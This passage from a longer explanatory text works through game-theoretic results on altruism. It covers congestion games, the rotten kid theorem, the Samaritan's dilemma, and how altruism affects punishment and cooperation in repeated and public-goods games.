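The price of anarchy describes only the worst game at each weight, and that game may be harmless at another weight. A rise in the price of anarchy therefore doesn't mean that altruism makes the typical game worse, or even that it makes any particular game worse by that amount. Milchtaich instead studies how the material payoffs change when the weight rises and the game stays the same.

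The price of anarchy also doesn't measure how likely the worst equilibrium is. Suppose Ann and Bob, with α = 0.5, each start in a random warehouse, and one of them, picked at random, gets the first chance to move. If they start in different warehouses, whoever moves joins the other, even if that means moving to the expensive one. They therefore reach the worst equilibrium, with both in the expensive warehouse, half the time. This result depends on them moving one at a time.

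Altruism also lowers the limit on the cost of the *best* equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that when costs are linear, the best equilibrium has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum. At α = 0.5 this limit is 1.33, which is below the exact worst case of 1.58 for selfish players. For cost sharing among n players, the limit is (1 − α)H + α, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With ten players, it falls from 2.93 at α = 0 to 1.96 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1.

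Except for the last row, the limits in the table also apply outside equilibria. They hold for the average cost of learning agents as long as, in the long run, no agent could have lowered its effective cost by sticking to one fixed action. The last row covers only equilibria in which no player randomises. If two players each choose between two machines by tossing a coin, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine, they choose the same machine half the time. The expected total cost is then 3, compared with 2 if they used separate machines. Even full altruists have no reason to change, because both machines have the same expected effective cost for them. With more players and machines, the ratio of the expected total to the lowest possible total approaches 2 at any level of altruism.

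In the 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism helps or hurts in such games.

### Mixing altruists with selfish players

The bounds for games in which each driver is a negligible share of traffic assume that everyone puts the same weight on others' payoffs. A mixed population can do worse than a selfish one, as in this slightly modified version of Brown's three-road example. Road A always takes 19 minutes, road C always takes 10, and road B takes 20x minutes, where x is the fraction of traffic using it. Half the traffic consists of self-driving cars, which can't use C. If all the traffic is selfish, the self-driving cars take B, the other drivers take C, and everyone spends 10 minutes.

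If the self-driving cars have α = 1, each one on B counts its own 10-minute trip plus the 10 minutes it adds to the trips of others. The total of 20 minutes is more than the 19 minutes on A, so it switches to A. This makes B faster than C, and the selfish drivers move to B until it takes 10 minutes again, so they gain nothing. The altruists spend 19 minutes instead of 10, and the average rises to 14.5. In Brown's version, A takes the equivalent of 20 minutes and the average can reach 15, or 1.5 times the average when all drivers are selfish. This is the worst possible ratio for linear delays on *series-parallel* networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. If delays can rise with the fourth power of traffic, the ratio can reach 3.

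The altruists' sacrifice is useless here because they can't use the road the selfish drivers leave empty. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that adding full altruists never increases total delay in a series-parallel network if every driver can take every route the roads allow. If some routes are closed to everyone, the guarantee fails because the network can reproduce *Braess's paradox*, in which an extra road makes everybody slower.

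When drivers choose among parallel roads that are all open to everyone, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the price of anarchy that depends on the whole distribution of weights. With linear delays, the limit is 1.07 if everyone has α = 0.5, but 1.14 if half the drivers are full altruists and half are selfish. For a given average weight, the limit is lowest when everyone has the same weight. On more complicated networks, the price of anarchy can be unbounded even if nearly all the drivers are full altruists.

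Players may also care about some people and not others. Bilò considers discrete players with linear costs, where each pair can have its own weight and nobody cares more about another player than about themselves. The price of anarchy is 17/3, or about 5.7, compared with 3 when everybody cares fully about everybody. It is still 17/3 even if friendships are mutual and players care fully about their friends and not at all about strangers.

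### Why there may be no pure equilibrium

If players have different weights, there may be no *pure* equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). Hoefer and Skopalik show this with three selfish players, one full altruist and two identical resources. A resource costs each user 4 if it has one user, 8 if it has two, 9 if it has three and 11 if it has four.

With two players on each resource, the total cost is 32. The altruist moves because that lowers the total to 31, with three players at a cost of 9 each and one at 4. A selfish player on the crowded resource can then lower its cost from 9 to 8 by switching, which restores the even split. The altruist moves again, and the cycle continues. Having all four players on one resource isn't an equilibrium either, because any selfish player would leave. Any α above 0.5 produces the same cycle, because the altruist's move raises its own cost by 1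 and lowers the others' total cost by 2.

Four selfish players would settle on the even split, and four full altruists would settle on three and one. More generally, if all players have the same weight, a single number falls whenever any player makes a move that lowers its own effective cost. That number can't fall forever in a finite game, so the players must eventually stop moving. If the weights differ, one player's improvement can undo another's.

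Hoefer and Skopalik found such a number for linear costs, even when each player has a different level of altruism from 0 to 1. A pure equilibrium therefore always exists, and players who improve one at a time will reach one, though it may take exponentially many moves. When each player picks a single resource, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed if every additional user raises the cost by at least as much as the one before. The costs in the four-player example break this rule, since the second user adds 4 and the third adds only 1. In road networks, even quadratic delays can rule out a pure equilibrium, and deciding whether one exists is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast for all large networks. With Bilò's pairwise weights, three players may have no pure equilibrium even when costs are linear, if one cares about another more than the other cares in return.

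## When others act first and expect help

In most of the games so far, the players choose at the same time. But someone who acts before an altruist can predict how she will respond and plan around it. Economists have two classic results about this, which seem to contradict each other, though one model produces both. According to Gary Becker's *rotten kid theorem* (1974), the prospect of an altruist's help leads even a selfish person to act in everyone's interest. In the *Samaritan's dilemma*, named after James Buchanan's 1975 essay, the same prospect leads people to do too little for themselves.

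### A gift that depends on total income

Suppose Ann has an income of 90 and Bob, who is selfish, has 30. Bob first does something that may change either income, and Ann then decides how much to give him. Each person's material payoff is the natural logarithm of what they consume, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. Ann maximises

ln(Ann's consumption) + α ln(Bob's consumption)

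She gives until another dollar would be worth as much to her in her own hands as in Bob's. If Y is their total income and C is Bob's consumption, this happens when 1/(Y − C) = α/C, so

C = αY/(1 + α)

At α = 0.5, Ann brings Bob's share up to a third of the total, however they divided it before. Here a third is 40 of the 120, so she gives him 10. If he already has more than a third, she gives nothing, because she can't take money from him.

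Suppose Bob could gain 6 by doing something that costs Ann 9. Their total income would fall to 117 and his third of it to 39. Ann's gift would drop from 10 to 3, so he would lose 7 to gain 6, and he refuses. For the same reason, he would give up 6 to raise Ann's income by 9. As long as she keeps giving, Bob does best by maximising their total income, even though he doesn't care about her.

Ann isn't punishing Bob when she cuts her gift. Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that she doesn't even need to know he was responsible. Her gift would fall by the same 7 if a storm cost her 9 and Bob found 6 in the street.

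The gift has to be large enough that the risk of losing it deters Bob. If Bob started with 38 instead of 30, Ann would give him only 4.67, so he would gain by taking the 6 even though he would lose the whole gift. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, proves the theorem for a household with any number of selfish members, but assumes that the head gives money to all of them whatever they do.

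### Why Bob turns down a job

Suppose instead that Bob can take a job that pays 6. The work is tiring, and he would need an extra 3 of consumption to make up for it. If he lived alone, he would take the job. With Ann's help, his earnings raise their total income to 126 and his share to 42, so he keeps only 2 of the 6. That is less than the 3 he needs, so he stays at home.

Both would prefer that Bob take the job and Ann give him 8. She would then consume 82 instead of 80, and he would consume 44 instead of 40, a gain that more than covers his effort. But once Bob has earned the money, Ann will want to give him only 6. He knows this, so he doesn't take the job.

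### What separates the two results

The order of moves matters in both cases, but in opposite directions. The table compares the outcomes when Ann decides on her gift last and when she hands over 10 at the start and can't change it.

| Bob's opportunity | Ann decides last | Ann gives 10 first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 6 at a cost of 9 to Ann | He refuses: Ann 80, Bob 40 | He accepts: Ann 71, Bob 46 |
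| Earn 6 through effort worth 3 to him | He refuses: Ann 80, Bob 40 | He accepts: Ann 80, Bob 46 |

A fixed gift gets Bob to work, but it also removes his reason not to harm Ann. Becker didn't discuss the order of moves, but Jack Hirshleifer did in 1977, citing King Lear, who gives away his kingdom before he learns how his daughters will treat him.

Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, works out when moving first or last lets an altruist reach the outcome she likes best, whatever the exact form of her altruism. Moving first works if and only if the selfish person's action affects, on balance, nobody's payoff but his own. The job meets this condition, but the action that costs Ann 9 does not. Moving last works if and only if the selfish person can't change the "price" of his payoff, meaning how much the altruist has to give up to raise it by one unit. When only money is at stake,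 Bob can't change this price, because a dollar for him always costs Ann a dollar. He can lower it by staying at home, because he is then poorer and each dollar she gives raises his payoff by more. She responds by helping him more.

The result therefore depends on how effort enters Bob's payoff. So far his payoff has been the logarithm of his consumption minus a separate term for effort, and Ann's gift doesn't depend on that term. Suppose instead that effort works like a loss of 3 in consumption, so that his payoff is ln(consumption − 3). Ann now compensates him for it. If he takes the job, she gives him 8, which leaves him with 41 after subtracting the effort, instead of the 40 he would have without the job. He therefore takes the job even though she moves last.

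Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, gives the general condition for households whose head divides money among the members. Let a stand for everybody's actions and x_i for member i's spending. The theorem holds if it is possible to write each member's utility as

A(a)x_i + B_i(a)

The actions can make money more or less valuable through A, but must do so equally for everyone. They can also harm or benefit each person separately through B_i, as long as that effect doesn't depend on how much the person spends. Economists call this *conditional transferable utility*, because once the actions are fixed, the head can transfer utility between members one for one. Selfish members then choose the actions that maximise A(a) times family income plus the sum of the B_i. Taking the logarithm of the whole expression makes no difference, because it doesn't change how anyone ranks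 the options.

Friedman's example of the theorem is a boy who enjoys kicking his little sister. He won't kick her if the dollar value of his pleasure is less than that of her pain, because their parent will compensate her by giving him less. This is correct if the pleasure and the pain are equivalent to fixed sums of money. But if each is a separate term added to the logarithm of the child's consumption, the kick doesn't change how the parent wants to divide the money, so the boy loses no money by kicking her.

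Bergstrom lists several ordinary situations in which the theorem fails, such as when children value leisure, choose between spending now and later, or face all-or-nothing decisions like whether to move away. Some failures may be avoidable. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that the theorem can hold under a weaker condition if the head treats the children's utilities as substitutes, so that when one child's utility becomes harder to raise, she shifts towards raising the others' instead.

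Biologists have had a similar debate. Richard Alexander argued that natural selection favours offspring that maximise their family's reproductive success, and Richard Dawkins objected that an animal values a sibling's reproduction only half as much as its own. Bergstrom describes a genetic model, developed with Carl Bergstrom, in which either side can be right. One gene controls an animal's behaviour in youth and another its behaviour as a parent. If the two are usually inherited together, offspring tend to act in their parents' interest. If they often separate, some offspring can "blackmail" their parents into giving them more than is best for the family.

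### Saving too little

Much of the research on the Samaritan's dilemma concerns saving. Suppose Bob receives 100 this year and nothing next year, while Ann receives 100 next year. Bob's material payoff is the sum of the logarithms of his consumption in the two years. Ann consumes only next year, when she sees what he has saved and decides how much to give him.

If Ann is selfish, Bob saves 50 and consumes 50 each year. If she will help, he expects to get a fixed share of the sum of 100 and his savings next year. Each dollar he saves then lowers this year's consumption by at least 1% and raises next year's by at most 1%, so he saves nothing. Relying on Ann becomes worthwhile when α reaches 1/3. At that weight she gives him 25, and he is indifferent between consuming 50 in both years and consuming 100 this year and 25 the next.

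A tiny increase in α around 1/3 therefore lowers Ann's consumption from 100 to 75 and makes Bob no better off. Bob gains at higher weights, but joint welfare stays below its selfish level until α reaches 1, where the two are equal. Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, analyses the more general case in which Bob gives next year a weight β below 1. The outcome is inefficient, even when judged by the players' effective payoffs, whenever α is between about 1/3 and 1/(1 − β). If β is 0.9, the upper limit is 10.

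Lagerlöf also describes work by Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman in which both classic results occur in one family. A child takes an action that affects everybody's income and also decides how much to save. If the parent will give money later, the child chooses the action that maximises family income, as Becker predicted, but saves too little.

It would be natural to blame this on Bob's selfishness. But Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, show that two people who care about each other can have the same problem. Suppose Ann and Bob both have weight α, and Ann will be the one giving money. If Bob saves another dollar, he gets α/(1 + α) of it and Ann keeps 1/(1 + α). She consumes 1/α times as much as he does, so a dollar adds only α times as much to her material payoff as it would to his. He multiplies that by α again, because it is her payoff and not his own. To Bob,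 the saved dollar is therefore worth

α/(1 + α) + α² × 1/(1 + α) = α

times as much as a dollar he could keep entirely. At α = 0.5, he treats half of what he saves as lost, compared with two thirds if he were selfish. The distortion disappears only at α = 1.

Lindbeck and Weibull apply the idea to a welfare office and its client, and to two units of the same organisation. A unit that expects the other to cover its losses has what the economist János Kornai called a *soft budget constraint*.

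When both people save at the same time, there can be two equilibria, which Barczyk and Kredler (2021) describe in *Blast from the past* for a parent and a child with a middling amount of wealth. In the "virtuous" equilibrium, both expect the child to be self-sufficient, and the child saves a lot. In the "rotten" one, both expect the parent to help, and the child saves little. Hertzberg (2011), in *Exponential Individuals, Hyperbolic Households*, finds a related problem in households that share a single account. If each member cares more about their own spending than the other member does, they spend their shared wealth too quickly and would pay for a way to commit to a plan.

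These models leave out the possibility that altruists may work harder so that they can help someone else. *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) includes this motive. In its model, two siblings each choose how hard to work, which determines their chances of a high or a low income, and a sibling who does well can then share with one who does badly. As α rises, each sibling has more reason to rely on the other, but also more reason to earn enough to help.

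In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, the low income is 40% of the high one. Nobody shares if α is below 0.4, and each sibling has a 45% chance of the high income. As α rises to 0.6, the siblings work less and the chance falls to 41%. At α = 1 they work slightly harder than selfish siblings, and the chance is 46%. Sharing also protects the siblings against bad luck, so their expected material payoffs can rise even when effort falls. Alger and Weibull prove that this happens as soon as α is high enough for the siblings to share, and that the payoffs are highest at α = 1.

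### Committing, and what it costs

Ann could avoid the saving problem if she could bind herself before Bob decides. The table compares three possibilities at α = 0.5.

| | Bob this year | Bob next year | Ann next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann decides after Bob has saved | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Ann fixes her gift at 33.3 in advance | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Ann commits to giving nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 |

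Fixing the gift in advance leaves Ann no worse off than in the first row, makes Bob much better off, and produces the highest joint welfare. But with a weight of 0.5 on Bob's payoff, Ann would most like him to support himself, as in the third row, which is the outcome he likes least.

Ann's promise to give Bob nothing is hard to believe, because if he ignores it and spends everything, he will have no income and she will want to give him 33.3. Buchanan wrote that it takes "strategic courage" to refuse help now so that people behave better later. He made no assumption about why Samaritans help. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds altruism to his model and finds that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma. The model must also include how much a Samaritan dislikes helping someone who doesn't reciprocate. The paper also finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to have the courage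 to refuse. The same reluctance to let others go without weakens altruists' punishments in repeated games, and it can attract partners looking for someone to exploit.

One way to avoid this is to stop the altruist from deciding how much to help. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, report that Buchanan recommended institutions that would avoid personal involvement in welfare programmes, along with an ethic of individual responsibility. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* examines an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, as a case of private organisations binding themselves with rules. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security, which makes people save whether or not they expect help. But a fixed rule can't respond to circumstances. If Bob loses his savings through bad luck, Ann can't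 increase her gift, so it insures him poorly.

Ann could also tie her help to what Bob does. In the job example, she might offer him 8 if he works and nothing if he doesn't. This would get him to work, but only if he believed her. If he stayed at home, she would want to give him 10, so tying help to effort needs just as much commitment as a fixed gift. She would also need to know whether he had worked. Another version ties the gift to a particular use. Lagerlöf cites models in which a government makes its first transfer as an investment that can't be cashed in, which stops the recipient from spending it at once and coming back for more.

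Sometimes a small early gift is enough to stop someone from overspending and then relying on help. Suppose Bob has 136 this year and nothing next year, and Ann has 100 each year but can't save. With α = 0.5, Bob's best plan is to spend 118, save 18 and receive 21 from Ann next year. If she gives him 1 this year, he does slightly better by saving half of his 137 and living on that next year without her help. The gift makes him spend 49.5 less this year. Barczyk and Kredler call this a "shot to autarky" and show that it must occur under weak conditions. Ann doesn't have to promise anything about next year, because Bob won't need her help then. But the poorer he is, the larger the early gift has to be.

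In another version of Lagerlöf's model, Ann's ignorance of recipients' preferences can reduce under-saving. Some recipients care more about next year's consumption than others, and Ann would give those recipients more if she could identify them. They can convince her by saving an amount the others would be unwilling to match. Only the recipients who care more about next year under-save less as a result, and if α is high enough, they may save too much.

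### Evidence from families

If Ann is giving money to Bob and a dollar of income is moved from her to him, their total income doesn't change. Each should consume as much as before, so her gift should fall by exactly a dollar. Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested this in 1997 with survey data on American parents and their adult children. They estimated that moving a dollar the other way, from a child who receives gifts to the parents who give them, raises the gift by less than 13 cents.

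If gifts respond so weakly, both classic effects should be small. In the first example, Bob would choose to gain 6 at Ann's expense, because her gift would fall by less than 1.2. He would also take the job, since he would keep more than 5 of the 6 he earned.

Two earlier studies, which Povey (2012) reviews in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, tested whether who receives the income in an extended family affects who consumes what. It shouldn't if a single altruistic head gives to everyone, but it clearly did in both the United States and Japan. Povey cautions that this doesn't necessarily show that altruism is weak, since relatives may conceal their circumstances or be too well off to receive gifts. He adds that parents tend to leave their children equal bequests even when the children's incomes differ, although an altruist like Ann would leave more to the poorer child.

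Barczyk and Kredler also show that the one-for-one prediction can fail when people save, because a small change in a child's wealth can switch the child from relying on help to being self-sufficient. They report that a 2020 model by Chu, with two altruistic agents who save over their lives, produces a response close to the low one in the American data. They have reservations about Chu's numerical methods, but if Chu is right, the 13-cent estimate doesn't rule out altruism.

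Alger and Weibull cite some direct evidence on effort. In Mali, Jean-Paul Azam and Flore Gubert found that people who receive money from relatives elsewhere work less when those payments increase, as the Samaritan's dilemma predicts. Researchers studying a 1698 census in Slavonia expected households with well-supplied relatives nearby to take fewer precautions against a bad harvest, but these households tended to grow more kinds of crop. Alger and Weibull suggest that they were preparing to help their relatives as well as themselves. This explanation fits their model, though the number of crops a household grew is only indirect evidence of why it grew them.

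## Sustaining cooperation when altruists must punish

When the same players meet repeatedly, even selfish ones can cooperate, because each can threaten to stop if the other defects. Altruism has two opposing effects on this cooperation. An altruist is less tempted to defect, since defecting hurts someone they care about. But an altruist's threats are also weaker, because carrying them out would hurt that person too, just as Ann would find it hard to refuse Bob money once he had spent everything. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Which effect is larger depends on the game and on how the players punish.

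### Grim trigger in Games A and B

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players. Under the *grim trigger* strategy, each player cooperates until someone defects, and then both defect forever.

Alger and Weibull work out when this strategy sustains cooperation between two players with the same α. A player who keeps cooperating has an effective payoff of (1 + α)R in every round. A player who defects gets T + αS once and (1 + α)P in every later round. Future rounds have a total weight of δ/(1 − δ) relative to the current one, so cooperating is at least as good if

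(1 + α)R ≥ (1 − δ)(T + αS) + δ(1 + α)P

Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ [T − R − α(R − S)]/[T − P − α(P − S)]

The threat must also be credible. Once someone has defected, each player must prefer defecting against a defector, which requires α to be no higher than α_D. As long as the threat is credible, altruism makes cooperation easier, because it reduces the temptation to defect while the punishment still leaves each player with a material payoff of P.

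In Game A, the players need δ ≥ (1 − 4α)/(3 − 2α) to sustain cooperation. This minimum falls from 1/3 for selfish players to zero at α = 1/4, where mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of a single round and the players no longer need a threat. The threat stays credible until α = 2/3, so it is available whenever the players need it.

In Game B, the threat stops being credible at α = 1/4, but the players need one until α reaches 2/3. Below 1/4, grim trigger works if δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it fails however patient the players are. With α = 0.5, a player whose partner is going to defect forever gets an effective payoff of 5 per round from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it won't carry out its side of the punishment. Selfish players with a discount factor of 0.9 can therefore use grim trigger in Game B, while equally patient players who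 care about each other can't. (Alger and Weibull say that Kantian players avoid this problem in Game B, but by their own formulas grim trigger also fails for Kantians with κ between 1/3 and 1/2.)

### A punishment that altruists will carry out

Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation in Game B between these two weights, but another punishment can. Alger and Weibull write that cooperation there is "not sustainable at all", but they consider only grim trigger and say in a footnote that other strategies for the repeated game are outside the paper's scope.

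In the middle range, a single round of Game B is a game of chicken, so it has two unequal equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that if one of them defects alone, they will switch permanently to the equilibrium the defector likes less. If Ann defects, she must cooperate from then on while Bob defects. Neither can then gain by deviating, because each is already making the best reply to the other.

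If Ann sticks to mutual cooperation, her effective payoff is 6 + 6α per round. If she defects, she gets 10 once and 10α per round afterwards. She therefore cooperates if

6 + 6α ≥ (1 − δ)10 + δ × 10α

or

δ ≥ (4 − 6α)/(10 − 10α)

At α = 0.5, the players need a discount factor of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for selfish players. No harsher punishment is possible at this weight, because Ann can get at least 5 by cooperating, whatever Bob does.

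The players could also respond to a defection by switching to the equilibrium in which both randomise. This treats them equally, but it requires more patience. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each punishment sustains cooperation in Game B.

| α | Both defect forever (grim trigger) | Both randomise forever | Switch to the defector's least preferred equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
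| 0 | 0.50 | Not available | Not available |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | Never works | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | Never works | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | Never works | 0.47 | 0.10 |

If players use the best punishment available at each weight, more altruism always makes cooperation easier in Game B. Cooperation fails in the middle range because of grim trigger, not altruism itself. The same is true of other prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for the pair. Grim trigger has a gap only where α_D is lower than α_C, and between those two weights the one-round game is always chicken, so players can use its unequal equilibria as punishments.

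Povey (2012) notes that the harshest punishments are often ones that everyone would like to call off. Under grim trigger, two players stuck in mutual defection would both be better off if they agreed to forget what happened. The unequal punishment also avoids this problem. At α = 0.5, Bob's effective payoff during the punishment is 10 per round, more than the 9 he got from mutual cooperation, so he does not want to forgive Ann.

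This punishment requires the players to agree on who defected, and a player who defects by mistake gets a material payoff of 0 forever. A shorter punishment would be more sensible if mistakes are likely. At α = 0.5, Ann gains 1 by defecting and loses 4 in a round of punishment, so one round followed by a return to cooperation is enough to deter her if δ is at least 0.25.

### When the punishment gets milder

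The middle column of the table is a small example of the effect that worried Bernheim and Stark. As α rises from 0.25 to 0.6, the players become less tempted to defect, but they also cooperate more often when they randomise. The punishment weakens faster than the temptation does, so the players need more patience to sustain cooperation.

Bernheim and Stark's example, which Alger and Weibull retell, is a sharing game. Each of two players has one unit of a different good and decides how much of it to keep, up to 99%. A player's material payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount kept and the amount received. The pair does best when each keeps half, which gives each player 0.71. In a single round, selfish players keep 99% and get 0.32. Players with α = 1/9 keep 90% and get 0.55.

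Mild altruists therefore have much less to fear from a breakdown of cooperation. If players punish anyone who keeps too much by playing the one-round equilibrium forever, selfish players need a discount factor of at least 0.25 to sustain equal sharing, while players with α = 1/9 need at least 0.33. (Alger and Weibull put the increase at 40%, though their formula gives about a third.) The minimum rises towards 0.4 as α approaches 1. At α = 1, nobody wants to cheat, so equal sharing requires no patience.

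Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, works out when more altruism makes cooperation harder in a game where two players give each other gifts. This happens if altruism shrinks the loss from being punished by a larger percentage than the gain from cheating. Whether it does depends on how the cost of giving rises with the size of the gift. If a gift of size a costs the giver a², the discount factor needed to sustain the best gifts falls from 0.5 for selfish players towards 0.33 as α approaches 1. If it costs a⁴, the required discount factor rises from 0.25 for selfish players to about 0.37 at α = 0.25, then falls towards 0.33.

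The difference arises because small gifts cost almost nothing when the cost is a⁴. Two players with α = 0.1 who have stopped cooperating still give each other a good deal, so each gets 60% of their payoff from full cooperation. When the cost is a², each gets only 19%.

Nakao cites two studies of lending as evidence that altruism can weaken enforcement. Timothy Guinnane found that a system of rural credit cooperatives that had succeeded in nineteenth-century Germany failed in Ireland, and argued that borrowers with close social ties couldn't credibly threaten defaulters. Christian Ahlin and Robert Townsend found worse repayment in Thai lending groups with stronger ties. Both findings fit the theory, but close ties between borrowers can affect repayment in other ways, such as by making it easier to collude against the lender, so this is fairly weak evidence about altruism.

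Bernheim and Stark's and Nakao's results both assume that the players punish by returning to the one-round equilibrium. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, finds that a better punishment doesn't always remove the problem, despite what Game B might suggest. In his game, people drinking in neighbouring gardens finish their bottles one at a time, and each either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into someone else's garden. Throwing a bottle lowers the victim's payoff by 1 and raises the thrower's by some amount between 0 and 1, depending on how far away the bin is. If anyone throws a bottle, everyone who finishes later is supposed to throw theirs at the culprit, and anyone who refuses becomes the new target.

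Suppose every saving between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the best possible punishments, selfish people can keep the island free of litter if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. People with weight α = 0.42 need a δ of only 0.42, the lowest requirement at any weight. But people with α = 0.9 need about 0.79. They dislike throwing bottles at a culprit, and the threat of becoming the target doesn't deter them much, because they hardly mind whether the bottles land in their own garden or someone else's. For any δ below 1, people can't keep the island free of litter if α is close enough to 1.

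High weights cause trouble here but not in Game B because in Povey's game someone whose bin is far enough away is tempted at any weight below 1. In Game B, the temptation disappears at α = 2/3. Povey argues that the resulting loss is often more than negligible. But it must be small at very high weights. Even without punishment, people with α = 0.9 throw a bottle only when doing so saves them more than 0.9, so the expected loss is 0.005 per bottle, compared with 0.5 for selfish people.

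Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand studied whether altruism matters in repeated play by comparing how much people gave away in a one-off division of money with how they played a noisy repeated prisoner's dilemma. More generous people cooperated more when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium, but generosity wasn't correlated with cooperation when such an equilibrium existed. So altruism seems to help where threats can't sustain cooperation, and the experiment found no evidence that it hurts otherwise.

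### Altruists who let free riders off

In larger groups, punishing a defector by refusing to cooperate harms everyone else too. Many experiments on public goods therefore let players pay to reduce a particular person's payoff. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) shows that altruism can reduce cooperation in this setting too, even if the game is played only once.

In their model, each of n people contributes an effort e between 0 and 1, which reduces their own payoff by e²/2. Each unit of effort gives every member of the group φ, where φ is between 1/n and 1. The group does best if everyone contributes 1, but a selfish person who faces no punishment contributes only φ. After seeing the contributions, any member can reduce another's payoff by s, which reduces the punisher's own payoff by s²/2.

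Each person's weight on member j's payoff, before dividing by n − 1, is

a + λ(2e_j − 1)

Here a is unconditional altruism and λ is the strength of *reciprocity*, which makes people value the payoffs of high contributors more and those of low contributors less. If the total is negative, people enjoy harming j. They punish until the cost of a little more harm equals the satisfaction it brings, so someone who contributes e suffers a total harm from the rest of the group of

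λ(1 − 2e) − a

if this is positive, and none otherwise. To escape punishment altogether, a person must contribute at least 1/2 − a/(2λ). The more altruistic the group, the less anyone has to contribute to be left alone.

Hwang and Bowles assume that λ is positive and 2λφ is below 1, and prove that contributions then fall as a rises from λ(1 − 2φ − 4λ) to λ(1 − 2φ). (If the lower limit is below −λ, the range starts at −λ.) Within this range, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment. Below it, they contribute little enough to attract some punishment, and above it they contribute more than they need to avoid punishment because they care about the group. More altruism raises contributions both below and above the range. The range where altruism lowers contributions is wider when reciprocity is stronger.

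Take a group of ten with φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.3. Nobody is actually punished in any of these four cases.

| Unconditional altruism a | Contribution | Material payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.38 |
| 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.38 |

A slightly spiteful group does best of the four, because its members have to contribute a lot to escape punishment. At a = 0.12, the altruism exactly cancels the hostility towards someone who contributes 0.3, so people behave as if they were selfish and faced no punishment. Altruism has to rise to 0.67 before the group contributes as much as it did with no altruism.

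These numbers are less alarming when converted to the altruism weight α. In this model a multiplies the mean of the others' payoffs, so in a group of ten α is a/9. The harmful range ends at α = 0.013, and contributions return to 0.5 at α = 0.07. Hwang and Bowles consider only values of a below 1, but extending their formula gives full contribution at about α = 0.23. A designer who gave ten agents a weight of 0.5 would avoid the problem, so it matters more for a community trying to become a little kinder than for a programmer who can choose any weight.

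The model assumes that people punish because they want to, not to change anyone's future behaviour, and Hwang and Bowles cite good evidence for this. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, people played the game only once, so punishing couldn't reform anyone. It also cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so it couldn't narrow the gap in payoffs. Even so, 60% of cooperators punished defectors. Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak had people play several rounds but didn't reveal any punishments until the end, and people still punished low contributors.

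The evidence that altruists punish less is thinner. Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues found that American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, which is a small effect. Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann found that Russian adults who contributed more to a public good punished low contributors less, after controlling for how far the target's contribution fell short of the punisher's. The model predicts that contributions fall when a whole group becomes more altruistic, which neither finding shows.

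Altruism could even make people punish more. Hwang and Bowles note that someone who cares about a free rider's victims may be angrier on their behalf, which would offset the reluctance to harm the free rider. The conflict might also disappear if some members of a group were altruists and others reciprocators, since nobody's kindness would then soften their own wish to punish, though Hwang and Bowles haven't analysed this case in detail. Such a mixture may not last. In evolutionary models they describe, unconditional altruists do better than reciprocators because they enjoy the same cooperation without giving up any of their own payoff to punish others. The altruists gradually replace the reciprocators, and free riders then take over.

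## Guarding a fixed weight against exploitation

An agent with α = 0.7 cooperates in Game A even when it knows that its partner will defect, because its weight is above the threshold of 2/3. It receives 0 while its partner receives 10.

Whether this is a failure depends on the standard. Joint welfare is 10, compared with 8 from mutual defection, so someone who cares only about the total should want the agent to accept its loss. An owner who lives on the agent's earnings would not want that.

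The effects on other players are harder to excuse. A partner that learns from its payoffs will learn to defect against this agent, because it gets 10 from defecting and 8 from cooperating. If the agent instead matched its partner's action, the partner would get 4 from defecting and 8 from cooperating, and joint welfare could reach 16.

Selfishness also spreads if successful agents have more offspring or more imitators. Suppose a fraction x of a population has α = 0.7, the rest are selfish, and pairs meet at random. The altruists get 8x on average and the selfish agents get 4 + 6x, which is higher for every x. The altruists die out, and the average payoff falls to 4. Both effects lower joint welfare, so they count against the weight even for someone who doesn't mind the altruist's loss.

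### When a positive weight survives

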